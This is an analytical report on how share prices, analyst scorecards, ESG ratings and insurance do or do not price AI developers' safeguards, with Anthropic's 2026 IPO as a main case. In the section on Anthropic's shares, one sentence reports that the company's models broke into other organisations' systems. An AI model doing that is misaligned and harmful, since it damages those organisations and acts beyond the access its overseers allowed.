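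There is less research on security certificates, and its results conflict. *The Effect of Information Security Certification Announcements on the Market Value of the Firm* (Deane et al., 2019) found that share prices rose on average when companies announced an ISO 27001 certificate. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no clear benefit to the companies' performance. Even if the rise in share prices is real, it might come from new customers that the certificate attracts, whether or not security improved.

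#### News about AI

Event studies of AI have mostly looked at what models can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies that are more sensitive to AI with those that are less sensitive, around the dates when five frontier developers released models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies news about AI agents and finds that the sharpest share-price falls on 24 February 2026 were among companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. Trading roughly doubled around that date in both service vendors' shares and the comparison group's, so the increase probably had other causes too.

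Individual incidents are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to the competition. Bard's error was also a product fault, which has little to do with whether anyone could steal the model.

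The clearest market reaction to safety news in 2026 came on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an index of chipmakers was down almost 6% that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1% to 2%. By the close, the Nasdaq had lost 0.6% and Nvidia 3.4%, according to *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (CBS News, 2026). If Nvidia normally moves 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq, its abnormal return was about −2.5%.

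The split between companies suggests that investors were thinking about spending. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would do the most harm to companies that sell AI equipment, because their customers could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they have. Luria also doubted that a real slowdown was under way. Other news that day makes the market's reaction harder to interpret. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the debate, had no publicly traded shares.

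#### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion in June to $1.5 trillion at its listing. Between those dates, one of its researchers resigned in protest over safety, and the company disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Investors still paid more than the expected price range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Fast-growing revenue could have outweighed a real loss of confidence, so the price doesn't prove that investors ignored the safety news.

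The share price has fluctuated since then. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) gives a market value of $1.75 trillion after the first day. On the second day the shares fell more than 11% while the Nasdaq fell more than 3%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026). *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) suggests that governance terms and the supply of shares help explain the weak first week, but nobody has tested this.

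EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the shares rose 10.98% to $91.88 on 4 December but gives no reason. They must have closed at about $82.79 the day before, about 7% below their price on 20 November. Anthropic announced its pause on new releases between those two dates. The pause may have caused the fall, but a share that can gain 11% in a day for no stated reason could also lose 7% in two weeks for reasons unrelated to safety.

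No study isolates the effect of an AI developer's safeguards on its value, and such a study would be difficult. Suppose the strict audit in the invented case moves a share by 0.29%, and the share's abnormal return typically varies by 3% a day. Researchers would need about 430 audit results to distinguish the effect from chance, since (2 × 3 ÷ 0.29)² ≈ 428. If investors treated a pass as permanent and the price moved by 2.9%, five results might be enough. Either way, auditors would have to publish comparable results for listed developers, including failures.

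### How analysts treat governance and safety

PitchBook's scorecard gives a rare view of how analysts weigh these matters. In June 2026, Rolfes scored Anthropic on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 |
| Durability of competitive advantage | 20% | 9.0 |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 |
| Independence in computing | 15% | 8.0 |

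The weighted total is 8.2, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI. A fifth of the score is for governance, by which Rolfes means the company's legal form, the founders' voting control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of the five dimensions measures whether a filter works or who can copy the weights.

Rolfes expected the governance score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus came out. A score of 5.5 would reduce Anthropic's total score by half a point. Rolfes also divided the company's price by its total score and calculated that investors were paying $117.7 billion per point. This ratio doesn't predict how the price would change if the score did, so it would be a misuse to conclude from it that half a point is worth $59 billion.

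Rolfes listed founder control through a special class of shares, which the prospectus later confirmed, as a reason to hold less of the stock, and a clean conversion to a public benefit corporation as a reason to hold more. On this scorecard, one part of Anthropic's safety structure therefore counts in the stock's favour and another counts against it.

The valuation depends on sales and costs. In Rolfes's scenarios, Anthropic is worth $550 billion to $875 billion if its gross margin is 40% to 50%, and $180 billion to $290 billion if the margin is below 35%. A few hundred million dollars of expected losses looks negligible compared with the difference between these scenarios.

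Safeguards can look like pure cost. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic would spend 56 cents on computing for each dollar of second-quarter revenue. If extra filters added 5% to that spending, the gross margin would fall from 44% to about 41%. An analyst would see the lower margin in the next accounts but would have no comparable figure for the disasters the filters prevented.

Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, covers Anthropic's value and its handling of risk separately. In *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, its analyst Khan (2026) set out optimistic and pessimistic cases for the company's value. In *Anthropic*, a note from the first day of trading, Khan (2026) advised investors to focus on adoption, capabilities and how much value the company captures. In *Sustainalytics*, Lupu (2026) reported that Morningstar's sustainability ratings business rated Anthropic's environmental,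 social and governance (ESG) risk as high, and asked how well AI companies manage the risks of increasingly powerful systems.

An ESG rating is a weak substitute for an audit, since raters work largely from what companies disclose and often disagree with one another. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings and found an average correlation of 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies typically agree almost perfectly. More than half of the disagreement came from agencies measuring the same thing in different ways. Ratings of AI safeguards can be expected to differ for the same reason, because nobody has agreed on how to measure them.

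### What insurers cover and charge

Insurers should have the best reason to price safeguards, because a bad estimate costs them money directly. So far many have preferred to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, including policies that protect directors. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion.

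An insurer may exclude a risk because it has no data or fears that many customers will claim at once, so an exclusion doesn't prove that it thinks a company is dangerous. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. But if all the companies use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer faces a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average is still 100, but 10,000 claims at once could bankrupt the insurer. Tomei and colleagues describe this as a serious problem because so many businesses rely on the same few models. To spread the risk beyond insurers, they suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens.

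Since April 2025, the startup Armilla has offered insurance through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start. Armilla assesses the tool first, so the buyer's evidence can affect whether it gets cover and at what price. These policies and AIUC's cover for AI agents mostly suit companies that use AI. A decline in a tool's accuracy is also much easier to insure than the theft of a frontier model.

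Cyber insurance suggests how pricing might develop. Tomei and colleagues cite it as a precedent because insurers charge less for good security and can turn away companies without it. But premiums can depend only loosely on security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 235 policies that insurers had filed with American regulators. Many insurers set prices mainly by the customer's size and industry, and the use of security information varied widely.

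There is no comparable public evidence on what frontier developers pay for insurance, or whether verified safeguards lower their premiums. Their cover seems small relative to their value. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. PitchBook valued OpenAI at $852 billion in June 2026, about 2,800 times the $300 million figure.

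Caps on insurance coverage limit what an investor can learn from a premium. Suppose an insurer covers the first $300 million of losses and estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The expected payment is $3 million a year. If an audit halves that chance, the insurer saves an expected $1.5 million a year and might pass some of it on, which would hardly affect a large developer's decisions. The insurer pays the same $300 million whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so an investor can learn very little about the worst outcomes from the premium.

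### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

Shareholders' losses are limited in the same way, on a larger scale. If a company can't pay what it owes, its shareholders lose their shares, but creditors and victims generally can't take the shareholders' other property. Suppose the $100 billion company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. The shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected cost is at most $100 million a year.

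A safeguard that removed this risk for $300 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but it would cost shareholders more than it was worth to them. They could therefore vote against it even with perfect evidence about the danger. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses the general case and shows that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care.

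The gap narrows as a company grows. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing, so on paper its owners could bear the whole $1 trillion, but a company that had just caused such a disaster would be worth far less by the time courts ordered it to pay. Victims would also have to prove that the company was responsible, and some harm, such as damage to a country's political system, may never lead to a successful lawsuit.

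But many shareholders also own shares in other companies. A pension fund with shares in thousands of businesses would lose money on many of them if an AI disaster hit the whole economy. Madison Condon argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such investors can gain by making one company reduce the harm it does to the others, even at that company's expense, with climate change as the main example. In the invented case, suppose a third of the $900 billion that the company can't pay falls on other businesses with the same owners. The owners' expected cost then rises from $100 million to $400 million a year, which makes the $300 million safeguard worth buying.

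That still leaves $600 million a year to fall on everyone else, including people who own no shares. The argument also matters only if some investor acts on it. A fund with 0.5% of every company would gain only $2 million a year from removing the $400 million risk, but would pay for its whole campaign. Other funds would benefit without paying, so each has a reason to wait for another to start. The same funds own chipmakers, cloud companies and rival developers that profit from faster AI development, and those profits may matter more to them than a rare disaster. At Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, the founders who control the votes probably have much of their wealth in a single company, so they have far less reason than a pension fund to worry about losses at other companies.
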